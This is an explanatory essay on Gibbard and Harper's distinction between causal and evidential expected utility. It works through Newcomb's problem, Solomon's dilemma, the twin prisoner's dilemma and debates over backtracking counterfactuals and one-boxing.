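# Gibbard and Harper's two kinds of expected utility and the case for taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem

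## What problem did Gibbard and Harper set out to solve?

Decision theory is the study of how a person ought to choose when she is unsure what her choice will lead to. Its central rule is to pick the act with the highest expected utility. In *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (1978), the philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper argued that "expected utility" covers two quantities, one based on what an act would bring about and the other on what the act is evidence for. The two often rank acts the same way, but not in Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about two boxes and a very good predictor. There, Gibbard and Harper favored the causal quantity. Their paper is one of the founding texts of causal decision theory, the view that a rational agent chooses by what acts would bring about.

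### Expected utility and dominance

Titelbaum's textbook chapter *Decision Theory* gives the example of someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella. She has two possible acts, and the world may be in one of two states, rain or dry. A state is a way the world might be that affects how her act turns out. Each act in each state leads to an outcome, and she assigns each outcome a number, called its utility, that measures how much she values it.

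| | Rain | Dry |
|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | 0 | −1 |
| Leave it | −10 | 0 |

She also has a degree of confidence in each state, between 0 and 1, which decision theorists treat as a probability. An act's expected utility is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by the probability of its state. If she gives rain a probability of 0.3 and dry weather 0.7, taking the umbrella has an expected utility of (0.3 × 0) + (0.7 × −1) = −0.7, and leaving it has an expected utility of (0.3 × −10) + (0.7 × 0) = −3. So she should take it, even though she thinks the day will probably stay dry, because getting soaked is so much worse than carrying an umbrella she doesn't need.

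One act dominates another if it has the better outcome in every state of the world under consideration. Neither umbrella act dominates, since each does better in one state. When one act does dominate, the agent seems to need no probabilities to choose it. She does better with that act whichever state is actual, and any single set of probabilities over the states, used for both acts, gives it the higher expected utility.

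This can go badly wrong, as a student in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* illustrates. The student is wondering whether to study for an exam. If he is going to pass, he reasons, studying is wasted effort. If he is going to fail, studying is wasted effort too. So he had better not study. Schwarz, in *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, puts numbers on a version of the case:

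| | Will pass | Will fail |
|---|---|---|
| Study | 1 | −8 |
| Don't study | 5 | −2 |

Not studying is better in both columns, by 4 in one and by 6 in the other. The student's arithmetic is right, but by comparing the acts column by column he assumes that his choice can't affect which column he ends up in. Studying might move him from the right-hand column to the left. If it would, his real choice is between studying and passing, worth 1, and not studying and failing, worth −2.

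### Two ways to save the student

The statistician Leonard Savage, whose *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) is still the best-known theory of choice under uncertainty, excluded such tables. His states are features of the world over which the agent has no control, and each state has one probability, the same for every act. Expected utility is calculated as in the umbrella case, but only on a table whose states are independent of the agent's acts. This rules out a table with the states "will pass" and "will fail", because they depend on what she does.

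The student therefore has to redraw the table. He might sort the possibilities by how his result depends on his studying. Suppose he gives probability 0.2 to his being well enough prepared to pass either way, 0.7 to his passing only if he studies, and 0.1 to his failing regardless:

| | Would pass either way (0.2) | Would pass only by studying (0.7) | Would fail either way (0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
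| Study | 1 | 1 | −8 |
| Don't study | 5 | −2 | −2 |

Not studying no longer dominates, because studying does better in the middle column. The expected utility of studying is 0.2 + 0.7 − 0.8 = 0.1, and that of not studying is 1 − 1.4 − 0.2 = −0.6, so he should study.

To use this method, somebody first has to find the right states. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* gives the example of a smoker who is thinking of quitting. She would naturally divide up the possibilities by how long she will live, but smoking affects that, so on Savage's approach she has to divide them by how her body is disposed to react to smoke. Perhaps one can always contrive a suitable table, but the agent can't use the theory until she knows which states are independent of her acts. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey worried that people might face decisions in which they could not identify any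 such states.

Jeffrey's own theory, in *The Logic of Decision* (1965), lets the agent keep whatever table she likes and changes the weights instead. In place of the plain probability of a state S, he used its conditional probability given the act A. This is the probability that S holds on the supposition that A is the act she performs, and the definition is

P(S | A) = P(S and A) / P(A),

provided P(A) is not zero. If the student thinks there is a 0.5 chance that he will study, and a 0.45 chance that he will both study and pass, then his probability of passing given that he studies is 0.45 / 0.5 = 0.9. Suppose his probability of passing given that he does not study is only 0.2. With the original two-column table, studying now scores (0.9 × 1) + (0.1 × −8) = 0.1, and not studying scores (0.2 × 5) + (0.8 × −2) = −0.6. These are the totals from the three-column table, and no coincidence: the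 0.9 is just the 0.2 and the 0.7 from that table put together.

Jeffrey's rule also overturns dominance in less everyday cases. Titelbaum discusses one of Jeffrey's examples, in which a nation is deciding whether to build nuclear weapons and knows that its rival will make the same choice. War is worse if both sides have the weapons, and so is peace, because of accidents, so disarming dominates. An advocate of deterrence will reply that war is much less likely if both sides are armed. If the probability of war is 0.1 given arming and 0.8 given disarming, then with suitable utilities, arming has an expected utility of −10 and disarming −30. The advocate's probabilities are open to dispute, but if we accept them, the dominance argument for disarming is as poor as the student's.

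Dominance reasoning remains valid on Jeffrey's theory whenever the states are probabilistically independent of the acts, meaning that learning of the act doesn't change the probability of any state. P(S | A) then equals P(S), and his rule gives the same answers as Savage's. According to Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, Jeffrey wanted to deal with states that depend on acts without using causally loaded concepts. Conditional probability suited this aim because it measures how far one thing is evidence for another. For example, someone who tosses a coin of unknown bias and gets heads has some evidence that the next toss will come up heads, though the first toss has no effect on the second.

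So a state can be probabilistically dependent on an agent's choice even when it is causally independent of that choice, meaning that the choice would not affect whether the state holds. The distinction between the two kinds of independence doesn't matter in the student's case, since studying is evidence of passing only because it helps him pass.

### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised a case in which it makes a very large difference. The philosopher Robert Nozick published the case in his 1969 essay "Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice".

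An agent faces a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box holding either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or take both (two-boxing). A being with an excellent record of predicting such choices has already predicted hers. If it predicted one-boxing, it put the million in the opaque box. If it predicted two-boxing, it left that box empty. The agent knows all of this, and the contents of the boxes don't change while she decides. *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* (Schmidtz and Wright 2008) points out that both boxes are opaque in Nozick's original version, but this difference doesn't affect the problem. Nozick also specified that the being doesn't put in the million if it expects the agent to leave her choice to chance, so she can't get around the prediction that way.

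| | Being predicted one-boxing | Being predicted two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Dominance implies that she should take both boxes, because she ends up $1,000 richer with both than with one whether or not the million is already there.

By Jeffrey's rule, she should take only the opaque box. Because the being predicts reliably, the million is very probably there given that she takes one box, and the opaque box is very probably empty given that she takes both. Nearly all the probability in the top row therefore falls on $1,000,000, and nearly all the probability in the bottom row falls on $1,000.

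This was Nozick's point. Two principles that most decision theorists accepted, and that normally get along, give opposite instructions to the same person.

In 1969 Nozick formulated, and then rejected, a rule that would treat the dominance argument as a repeat of the student's mistake. The rule is to use dominance only if the states are probabilistically independent of the acts, and otherwise to use expected utility with conditional probabilities. It draws support from the fact that the dominance disappears if the table is redrawn with "the being predicted correctly" and "the being predicted incorrectly" as the states. Two-boxing then yields $1,000 if the prediction is correct and $1,001,000 if it is incorrect, while one-boxing yields $1,000,000 and nothing, so neither act is better in both states. Nozick explained again why he rejected the rule in a 1974 guest contribution to Gardner's *Reflections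 on Newcomb's problem*, a column in *Scientific American*.

His reason came from another example. A man knows that either S or T is his father, but not which. S died of a painful inherited disease that strikes in the middle thirties, and any child of S will die of it too. The same gene also brings a tendency towards scholarly behaviour. The man is choosing between graduate school and professional baseball, and he would somewhat prefer the academic life, whether or not he has the disease. But going to graduate school would be evidence that S is his father, so the conditional probability of an early death is higher given graduate school than given baseball. Under the rule, he should therefore play baseball.

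Nozick called this reasoning "perfectly wild". The man's parentage was settled decades ago. His choice about a baseball contract affects what he and everyone else should believe about his parentage, but it cannot change it. Nozick concluded that the validity of a dominance argument depends on whether the acts influence the states, not on whether the two are probabilistically independent.

Nozick knew the example had a weakness. If the gene works by making people like scholarship, then the man's preference for the academic life is already as much evidence that he has it as his choice would be, and turning to baseball at the last minute tells him nothing new. Nozick was also cautious about arguing from parallel cases. Whatever makes one case clear and another hard might be a reason to decide them differently, so anyone who offers the clear case must explain why the other is harder. He thought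 this applied to one-boxers too, since they had parallels of their own. For example, one correspondent had written to the magazine that Newcomb's problem was no different from a game in which the human moves first and in the open.

Of the first 148 letters from readers who tried to resolve the paradox, 89 favored taking only the second box and 37 favored taking both. The others proposed some form of cheating or found fault with the conditions of the problem.

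By this point decision theory had a rule for the student and a rule for the man with two possible fathers, but it was hard to see how one rule could cover both cases. Jeffrey's weights give the right answer about the exam and a bad one about the baseball career. Savage's method can give the right answer in both cases, but only if the agent has already worked out which states she cannot influence, which is the point in dispute. A better rule would have to count an act's influence on the world in its favour and ignore the act's value as a mere sign, without requiring the agent to sort her cases in advance.

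### Stalnaker's letter and the paper

Robert Stalnaker proposed such a rule in a letter to the philosopher David Lewis on 21 May 1972, having just come across Nozick's puzzle. The letter was later published as *Letter to David Lewis* (Stalnaker 1980). Four years before writing it, he had published a theory of conditionals on which "if A were so, S would be so" is true when S holds in the nearest possible world in which A holds. In the letter, he proposed to weight each outcome by the probability of a conditional, "if I were to do A, S would be so", where Jeffrey had used the conditional probability of S given A. Despite the similar names, a conditional probability is a ratio of two probabilities, while the probability of a conditional is a person's confidence that the if-sentence is true.

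Stalnaker's reason was that a person who deliberates compares what will happen if she does one thing with what would happen if she did something else. An act can be evidence for a desirable state without contributing to it, and he wrote that "only an ostrich" would count that as a reason for the act. Someone who chooses on such grounds tampers with the evidence while knowing that the facts will stay the same. He thought the dominant act was the only rational one in Newcomb's problem, provided causes do not run backwards in time, and his rule gave the same answer.

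Stalnaker still considered conditional probabilities the right guide to belief. An agent who has just taken both boxes should be willing to bet that she will not find the million, and if she had taken one box, she should have been willing to bet that she would. Stalnaker saw no reason for regret in this, because by acting differently she could have changed only the fair odds on the bet.

Stalnaker also saw a use for the rule outside Newcomb's problem. A man deciding whether to smoke might think two explanations of the link between smoking and cancer equally likely. One is that smoking causes cancer in some cases. The other is that a genetic disposition to cancer goes along with a nervous temperament that inclines people to smoke. The conditional probability of cancer given smoking reflects both the risk that smoking would create and the evidence it would give him about his genes. His confidence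 that he would get cancer if he were to smoke includes the risk that smoking would create and any risk he already runs, but not that genetic evidence. Stalnaker thought the man plainly needs this second probability to make his decision.

Stalnaker's letter was private, and Gibbard and Harper worked out the proposal and made it public, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records. They presented a much shorter version of their paper in August 1975 at the 5th International Congress of Logic, Methodology, and Philosophy of Science in London, Ontario. A full draft circulated from January 1976, when Northwestern University also issued it as a discussion paper, Gibbard and Harper (1976), *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*. The final text came out in 1978 in the second volume of *Foundations and Applications of Decision Theory*. Harper, Stalnaker and Glenn Pearce reprinted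 it in their 1981 collection *Ifs* (the copyright line has 1980), directly after Stalnaker's two-page letter.

Gibbard and Harper start from what they call a rough theory of rational decision-making. A person facing a major decision should ask, for each act she is considering, what would happen if she did it. They call a proposition of the form "if I were to do A, then S would hold" a counterfactual and write it A □→ S.

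## How do the two kinds of expected utility differ?

Gibbard and Harper took their account of these counterfactuals from Stalnaker. On this account, A □→ S is true if S holds in the nearest possible world where A holds. A possible world is a complete way things could be, and the nearest one where A holds is the one most like the actual world, apart from whatever has to change to make A true.

Suppose the woman with the umbrella took it this morning and it is now raining. She thinks that if she had left it at home, she would have got soaked. This counterfactual is true if she gets soaked in the nearest world where she leaves it. She does, because leaving an umbrella at home doesn't affect the weather, so it is raining there too. Worlds where she leaves the umbrella and the sun shines are further away, since the weather differs as well. Gibbard and Harper assume that there is always exactly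 one nearest world, a simplification that Dorst (2013) adopts from them in *Counterfactuals and Causal Decision Theory*.

Harper (2022), in *Decision Dynamics and Rational Choice*, uses a pair of sentences from Ernest Adams to show why the "were" and "would" matter. Most people accept "If Oswald didn't shoot Kennedy, then someone else did", because they know that somebody shot Kennedy. They are much less sure of "If Oswald hadn't shot Kennedy, then someone else would have", which would need something like a second gunman standing by. To judge the first sentence, we add its if-clause to what we already believe and see what follows. Judged this way, a smoker's confidence in "if I smoke, I have cancer" is her conditional probability of cancer given smoking. To judge the second sentence, we need beliefs about the causal circumstances.

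### The two formulas

Both kinds of expected utility start from the same numbers. An outcome O is a description full enough to settle everything the agent cares about, and D(O) is its desirability. The two quantities are

U(A) = Σ P(A □→ O) × D(O)

V(A) = Σ P(O | A) × D(O)

where Σ means that we add up the products for all the possible outcomes. V is Jeffrey's quantity. U is Stalnaker's, except that he attached the probabilities to states. Gallow, in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, points out that this makes no difference if each outcome is simply an act combined with a state. "If I were to do A, S would hold" is then the same proposition as "if I were to do A, A and S would both hold".

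Gibbard and Harper called V "value" and U "utility". V(A) measures how much the agent would welcome the news that A is going to happen, given everything she could infer from it. U(A) measures how well she can expect A to serve her ends.

Fusco's 2022 chapter *Counterfactuals and the Gibbard-Harper Collapse Lemma* gives the example of Adeimantus, who hopes that his mother will give him a certain brand of jacket for Christmas. Houses with that brand's catalogues are more likely to contain its jackets, so he thinks of leaving some catalogues around the house. But he believes that his mother has already bought the present. Finding catalogues that he hadn't put there would give him reason to be pleased. Putting them there himself takes effort and can't get him the jacket. The catalogues raise V because they are a sign that he will get the jacket, and the effort of putting them out lowers U.

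### When the two agree

Gibbard and Harper use two principles about counterfactuals to say exactly when U and V differ. The first is modus ponens: if A and A □→ S are both true, then S is true. The second is conditional excluded middle: for any A and S, either A □→ S or A □→ not-S is true. Both follow from Stalnaker's theory. If A is true, the nearest world where A holds is the actual one, so whatever holds in the nearest A-world actually holds. And since there is just one nearest A-world, S either holds there or doesn't.

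Conditional excluded middle also keeps the formula for U in order, because it ensures that the probabilities in the sum add up to 1. Gallow shows what could happen otherwise. Someone offers you a bet that pays $1 if a coin lands heads, and charges $100 for it. You would lose either $99 or $100. But suppose there is no fact about how the coin would land if you took the bet, so that "I would lose $99" and "I would lose $100" are both false. If you give both of them probability zero, the U-utility of the bet is zero, and this terrible bet comes out no worse than refusing it. (Whether there is always such a fact about a coin that nobody tosses is a question that later divided causal decision theorists.)

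From the two principles, Gibbard and Harper draw this consequence:

If A is true, then S is true exactly when A □→ S is true.

By modus ponens, if A and A □→ S are both true, then S is true. For the other direction, suppose that A and S are both true. By conditional excluded middle, either A □→ S or A □→ not-S is true. If A □→ not-S were true, then modus ponens would give not-S, which contradicts S. So A □→ S is true.

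They then use the consequence to work out how confident an agent should be in A □→ S given that she does A. Assume that P(A) is not zero. By the definition of conditional probability,

P(A □→ S | A) = P((A □→ S) and A) / P(A).

The consequence implies that "(A □→ S) and A" is true in just the same worlds as "S and A". Propositions that are true in the same worlds have the same probability, so we can put one in place of the other:

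P((A □→ S) and A) / P(A) = P(S and A) / P(A) = P(S | A).

Therefore P(A □→ S | A) = P(S | A). In *The Gibbard-Harper Collapse Lemma for Counterfactual Decision Theory*, Fusco observes that the proof requires only an assumption weaker than conditional excluded middle, namely that every world is nearer to itself than any other world is. She then uses the result in a later dispute about counterexamples to causal decision theory.

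The result lets us rewrite V in terms of counterfactuals:

V(A) = Σ P(A □→ O | A) × D(O).

The formula for V is the same as the formula for U, except that it uses the confidence the agent would have in each counterfactual after learning that she does A, rather than her present confidence. If learning this would not change her confidence in any of the counterfactuals, then U(A) = V(A). Otherwise, U and V can differ.

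For the student deciding whether to study, U and V are equal for each act because the probabilities used to calculate them are the same. His confidence that he would pass if he were to study is 0.9, and so is his conditional probability of passing given that he studies. For not studying, both probabilities are 0.2.

The agreement depends on the assumption that learning he will study tells him nothing about how well prepared he already is. If students who would fail whatever they did rarely study, then learning that he will study is evidence that he is better prepared, in addition to whatever good the studying would do him, so V(study) is higher than U(study).

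### Solomon and Bathsheba

Gibbard and Harper illustrate the disagreement with King Solomon, who is wondering whether to send for Bathsheba, another man's wife. (In the Bible, his father David does this.) Solomon believes that a king who acts unjustly probably lacks charisma, and that kings who lack charisma tend to face revolts. He also believes that unjust acts don't cause revolts. So he would see sending for Bathsheba as evidence of a coming revolt, but not as a cause of it.

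The following numbers are for illustration and are not Gibbard and Harper's. Let B be the proposition that Solomon sends for Bathsheba, and R the proposition that there is a revolt. He thinks it as likely as not that he will send for her, so P(B) = 0.5. His probability of revolt is 0.8 given that he sends and 0.2 given that he abstains. The desirabilities are:

| | No revolt | Revolt |
|---|---|---|
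| Send for Bathsheba | 10 | 1 |
| Abstain | 9 | 0 |

He would like to have Bathsheba, but he cares far more about keeping his throne. The V-utilities use the conditional probabilities:

V(send) = (0.8 × 1) + (0.2 × 10) = 2.8

V(abstain) = (0.2 × 0) + (0.8 × 9) = 7.2

For the U-utilities we need his confidence that there would be a revolt if he were to send, and that there would be one if he were to abstain. Since he is sure that his choice makes no difference to this, he is sure that these two counterfactuals are either both true or both false. He will in fact do one of the two acts. By the consequence that Gibbard and Harper drew, the counterfactual about that act is true exactly when there is a revolt, and the other counterfactual goes along with it. So he should give each of them the same probability as he gives to a revolt, which is (0.5 × 0.8) + (0.5 × 0.2) = 0.5. Then

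U(send) = (0.5 × 1) + (0.5 × 10) = 5.5

U(abstain) = (0.5 × 0) + (0.5 × 9) = 4.5

By V the king should abstain, and by U he should send for her. If he learned that he was going to send for her, his confidence in "if I were to send for her, there would be a revolt" would rise from 0.5 to 0.8, because he would have learned something unwelcome about what sort of king he is. His view of what causes revolts would stay the same.

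With these desirabilities, sending has the higher U-utility by 1, however likely he thinks a revolt is. Abstaining has the higher V-utility whenever the probability of revolt given sending exceeds the probability given abstaining by more than 1/9. So even a fairly weak correlation between sending and revolt is enough to make the two utilities rank the acts differently.

Unlike V, U also depends on how likely Solomon thinks he is to send. Suppose he becomes 90% confident that he will send, and his conditional probabilities stay the same. His probability of revolt is now (0.9 × 0.8) + (0.1 × 0.2) = 0.74, and the U-utilities fall to 3.34 for sending and 2.34 for abstaining. The ranking stays the same here because a revolt would lower his utility by 9 points whichever act he chose.

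The example has the same weakness as Nozick's story of the two possible fathers. If Solomon's longing for Bathsheba already reveals that he lacks charisma, acting on it may give him no further evidence of this, and V would then be higher for sending too.

### Which one should guide choice?

Gibbard and Harper held that U is the genuine expected utility. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, U indicates how effective an act is at attaining the agent's goals, and V indicates how auspicious it is. An agent choosing what to do wants to attain her goals. Solomon would be relieved to hear that he was going to abstain, but abstaining wouldn't make his throne safer, and he would have to give up Bathsheba.

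Andrew Bacon has since offered a different kind of argument for the causal quantity, based on the actual value of an act. An act's actual value is roughly how good things would in fact turn out if the agent did it. For Solomon, the actual value of sending is 1 if there would be a revolt and 10 if there wouldn't. He doesn't know which, so he averages the two values, weighted by their probabilities, and gets 5.5, his U-utility for sending. Any act's U-utility is its expected actual value in this way, when there is a fact about which outcome the act would have. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bacon (2022) showed that an agent maximizes expected actual value only by following causal decision theory, and he takes that expectation to be the basic guide to action.

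V(send) is not an average of this sort. If it were, sending would have a fixed value in each possible world, and V(send) would always be the average of those values, weighted by Solomon's probabilities for the worlds. The value would have to be 1 in a world where he sends and there is a revolt, and 10 in a world where he sends and there is no revolt. But no fixed value works for a world where he abstains and there is a revolt. If he divides his confidence equally between this world and the one where he sends and there is a revolt, V(send) is 1, so the value of sending in the abstaining world would have to be 1. If he instead divides his confidence equally between the abstaining world and the one where he sends and there is no revolt, V(send) is 10, so that same value would have to be 10.

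This need not trouble a defender of V much. Bacon's notion of actual value is itself counterfactual, since it concerns how things would turn out if the agent did something she may not do. Someone who doubts that choice should depend on counterfactuals will also doubt that it should depend on actual value so defined.

Evidentialists have reasons for such doubts. To calculate V, an agent needs only her desirabilities and conditional probabilities, not beliefs about what causes what or what would have happened otherwise. *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* counts this as an advantage, because many philosophers have found the concept of causation obscure, and Bertrand Russell wanted to drop the word "cause" from philosophy. Looking back, Harper grants that the counterfactuals he and Gibbard used bring in what one might call "metaphysical baggage", and that philosophers and linguists still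 don't agree on what makes such counterfactuals true.

Schwarz gives a second reason. Jeffrey's theory assigns a desirability to every proposition, not only to complete outcomes. A proposition's desirability is the average desirability of the ways it might be true, weighted by how likely each is given that the proposition is true. V(A) is the desirability of the proposition that the agent does A. So maximizing V means choosing the act that one would most like to be true. This sounds like common sense, but causal decision theorists have to say that it is sometimes irrational. In Solomon's case, they say that he ought to send for Bathsheba even though he would rather learn that he won't.

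But leaving out causal beliefs has a drawback. If Solomon goes by V, it makes no difference to his choice whether sending for Bathsheba would bring about a revolt or would only be a sign of one. Suppose his advisers persuade him that unjust acts do provoke revolts, and that charisma has nothing to do with it. His conditional probabilities of a revolt could still be 0.8 given that he sends and 0.2 given that he abstains. His confidence that there would be a revolt if he were to send would now also be 0.8, and if he were to abstain, 0.2. His U-utilities would become 2.8 for sending and 7.2 for abstaining, so by U he should now abstain. His V-utilities were already 2.8 and 7.2, and they would stay the same.

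## Why does U-utility favour taking both boxes, and is that right?

Gibbard and Harper treat Newcomb's problem like Solomon's. On their view, taking one box is a sign that the million is in the opaque box but wouldn't put it there. They think the dominance argument for taking both boxes is sound.

### Two restrictions on dominance

The student who argued himself out of studying went wrong because he applied dominance to states that depended on his choice. One way to prevent this is to use dominance only when the states are causally independent of the choice. Gibbard and Harper, as Dorst reports, define this with counterfactuals. A state S is causally independent of the choice between A and B if

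A □→ S is true exactly when B □→ S is true.

We can call dominance with this restriction causal dominance, and the rule that Nozick rejected probabilistic dominance. Probabilistic dominance instead requires the states to be probabilistically independent of the acts. Either restriction blocks the student's argument.

Causal dominance applies in Newcomb's problem, and it favors taking both boxes. The predictor acted before the agent chose, so her choice does not affect whether the million is there. Probabilistic dominance does not apply, because learning that she takes one box makes it much more likely that the million is there.

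### The calculation

Let m be the agent's probability that the million is in the opaque box. She thinks her choice makes no difference to this, so m is also her probability that it would be there if she took one box, and that it would be there if she took both. With desirabilities measured in dollars,

U(one box) = 1,000,000m

U(two boxes) = 1,001,000m + 1,000(1 − m) = 1,000,000m + 1,000

The U-utility of taking both boxes is 1,000 higher than that of taking one, whatever m is. Suppose the predictor is 99 per cent accurate. If the agent is nearly certain that she will take both boxes, m is about 0.01, and the U-utilities are about 10,000 for taking one box and 11,000 for taking both. If she is nearly certain that she will take only one, they are about 990,000 and 991,000.

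The V-utilities, with the same predictor, are

V(one box) = 0.99 × 1,000,000 = 990,000

V(two boxes) = (0.01 × 1,001,000) + (0.99 × 1,000) = 11,000

V favors one box even if the predictor is far less accurate than this. If its accuracy is r, V is 1,000,000r for one box and 1,001,000 − 1,000,000r for two, so one-boxing has the higher V whenever r is above 0.5005. Lewis gives an equivalent condition in *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, that the million be more probable given one-boxing than given two-boxing by more than 0.001.

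The two quantities can disagree even in realistic cases. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, describes predictors that use only present-day technology and statistical patterns, and might look at a participant's age or school grades. Neal hopes that everyone will see that taking both boxes is right in these cases. It is harder to feel that one can still affect what is in a box after picturing a statistician who filled it on the basis of school grades.

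### A perfect predictor

Gibbard and Harper recommend taking both boxes even if the agent is sure that the predictor is infallible. V is then 1,000,000 for one box and 1,000 for two, but U still favours taking both by 1,000. By "infallible" they mean that the predictor in fact always predicts correctly, which doesn't imply that the prediction would have been right if the agent had chosen differently. If she takes one box and finds the million, on their view she would have had $1,001,000 by taking both, and the predictor would have made a mistake.

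The agent is certain that nobody will leave with $1,001,000, yet that outcome has probability m in her calculation of U for two-boxing. Gibbard and Harper can accept this, since U is supposed to measure what an act would lead to, even an act she won't perform. But the mismatch makes it harder to believe that she should take both boxes.

Neal doubts that the two-box argument holds if the predictor is nearly perfect. He argues that it could reach such accuracy only by simulating the participant's thoughts. If functionalism is right, and having a mind depends on how a system works rather than what it is made of, the simulated participant would be conscious too. While deliberating, a participant then couldn't tell whether she was the real one or the simulation. If she is the simulation, her choice causes the predictor to fill the box or leave it empty. Suppose she thinks the two equally likely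 and cares about what the real participant gets. One-boxing then has a 0.5 chance of putting $1,000,000 in the box and a 0.5 chance of giving up $1,000, so causal decision theory itself favors one box. Neal allows that one might see this as breaking the rules of Newcomb's problem, and it does break the assumption that the box's contents are causally independent of her choice.

### The prisoner's dilemma between twins

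Gibbard and Harper observed that a prisoner's dilemma between psychological twins has the same structure as Newcomb's problem but no predictor. Suppose two people sit in separate rooms. Each may take $1,000 or leave it, and each also receives $1,000,000 if the other leaves it. Each is $1,000 better off taking the money, whatever the other does. But they think so much alike that each expects the other to choose as she does. Each gets $1,000,000 if both leave the $1,000, but only $1,000 if both take it.

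Leaving the money has the higher V, because it is excellent evidence that the other twin is leaving it too. Taking it has the higher U, because neither twin can influence the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the same reversal in the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, where conditional probabilities favor cooperating and causal probabilities favor not cooperating. Neal sides with the causal answer here as well.

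### Would the contents have been the same?

The calculation of U assumes that the agent's choice would not affect whether the million is there. Critics attacked this premise at once. Hunter and Richter (1978), whom *The philosopher's paradox* lists among the critics of causal decision theory, disputed the truth values and probabilities that Gibbard and Harper gave their counterfactuals. Horgan (1981), in *Counterfactuals and Newcomb's problem*, defended one-boxing by reading the counterfactuals so that the predictor would still have been right had the agent chosen differently.

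English allows a backtracking reading of conditionals, on which the past would have been different if a later act had been different. *Two-boxing is irrational* gives the example of someone obsessive about sleeping for eight hours, who went to bed at midnight and got up at eight. He can truly say, "If I had got up at 6am, I would have gone to bed at 10pm." Similarly, an undecided agent in Newcomb's problem can say that if she were to take both boxes, the predictor would have foreseen it and left the opaque box empty.

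Dorst shows how much this matters for U. He uses the desirabilities 0, 10, 100 and 101 for the four outcomes, from nothing up to $1,001,000, and supposes that the predictor is right in every nearby world, whichever act the agent chooses there. Then the million would certainly be there if she took one box and would certainly be missing if she took both:

U(one box) = (1 × 100) + (0 × 0) = 100

U(two boxes) = (0 × 101) + (1 × 10) = 10

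The formula for U hasn't changed, and it now favors one box by a wide margin.

Dorst thinks the agent's own confidence supports this way of describing the case. If she thought the predictor was wrong in many of the nearby worlds where she faces the choice, she could hardly be nearly certain that it was right in her own, because for all she knows, one of those worlds is the actual one. A causal theorist can answer that her confidence concerns the worlds that might be actual, and the predictor is right in nearly all of them. The counterfactual about the act she doesn't choose concerns a world with the same past and a different choice. She can think it very unlikely that such a world is actual and still use it to work out what the other act would have led to.

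Gallow (2021), in *Causal Counterfactuals without Miracles or Backtracking*, gives an example that helps the causal theorist explain why the agent should consult that world. You are standing on a roof with no safety net below, and a friend says that if you were to jump, you would die. You reply that you have no death wish, so if you were to jump, there would be a net and you would live. Both remarks sound true in context, but only your friend's helps you decide whether to jump, because jumping would not put a net there. Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, generalises this into a standard on which an option should be judged by worlds that match the actual one in every fact that the decision doesn't causally affect.

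The roof example is a good reason to keep backtracking counterfactuals out of U. It is a much weaker argument against V, because you can see that there is no net, so V also favors staying where you are. Horwich (1985), in *Decision Theory in Light of Newcomb's Problem*, similarly thinks that familiar decisions can't settle the dispute, because both theories give the same results for them. He also counts an arbitrary time bias among the faults of the causal approach.

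Excluding backtracking is a particular problem for Gibbard and Harper, because they hoped to define causal independence with counterfactuals but now need causal beliefs to pick out the right counterfactuals. Dorst illustrates the problem with a trip to the zoo. If he goes today, then a year ago he was one year away from going to the zoo, and if he doesn't go, he wasn't. By Gibbard and Harper's definition, this state of affairs isn't causally independent of his choice, though he can't cause anything to have happened last year. It seems to be really a fact about today, but their definition doesn't exclude it.

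John Martin Fischer thought a two-boxer could avoid the dispute by granting the backtracking counterfactuals and relying on dominance anyway. Carlson (1998), in *Fischer on backtracking and Newcomb's problem*, argued that this doesn't work. Given Dorst's calculation, someone who chooses by U can't do this in any case.

*Two-boxing is irrational* accepts Gibbard and Harper's reading but objects to how they use it. An agent who has decided to take both boxes expects $1,000. Her aim can't be to get as much money as possible, since she still believes that she will get a million if she takes one box. Her aim must be to get more than she *would* get by taking one. According to the paper, such an aim can justify an act only by giving rise to a further aim that she can describe without using "would". For example, if someone is determined to earn more than his rival would have earned, and believes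 that the rival would have earned $1 million, he acquires the plain aim of earning more than $1 million. The two-boxer believes that she would get nothing by taking one box, so her plain aim is to get more than nothing, and she can't deny that she will also achieve that aim if she takes one box.

She might answer that she does have a plain aim, which is to get the $1,000 in the transparent box. But she wants it only because it adds to her total, and she can explain "adds" only by comparing her total with what it would otherwise have been. A causal theorist will see nothing wrong with that, so the argument is unlikely to persuade anyone who already thinks choice is about such comparisons.

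### "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?"

One-boxers also have a much simpler argument. People who take one box nearly always leave with a million dollars, while people who take both nearly always leave with a thousand.

Gibbard and Harper replied that if someone is good at predicting behavior and pays well for predicted irrationality, irrational people will get rich. Lewis agreed, writing that two-boxers "never were given any choice about whether to have a million", because their opaque boxes were already empty. He preferred to say that the predictor "pre-rewards" irrationality, since the irrational choice doesn't cause the reward.

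The obvious retort is that the predictor pays for a choice, whatever the reasoning behind it. Someone who takes one box because she dislikes transparent boxes gets her million just as reliably as someone who has calculated the V-utilities. Calling this a reward for irrationality assumes that one-boxing is irrational, which is the point in dispute.

Lewis conceded that one-boxers can consistently reject his reply. To find a version they would have to accept, he imagined a predictor who announces that it will now reward whichever choice is irrational by the standard of V. No such predictor is possible, because once the agent believes that a choice goes with a million, that choice has the higher V and so is rational by that standard. A one-boxer can therefore never expect, when choosing, that the irrational choice will go with the million, and Lewis called the result a standoff.

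Gibbard and Harper's variant with both boxes transparent is harder for one-boxers to answer. The agent can see whether the million is there, and either way she gets $1,000 more by taking both boxes, so V and U both favor taking them. But the predictor still fills the box by the same rule. The people who usually find a million are those who will take only the one box even when they can see the extra $1,000, and they end up far richer than people who follow V. If being poorer is a sign of irrationality, it counts against evidential decision theory too.

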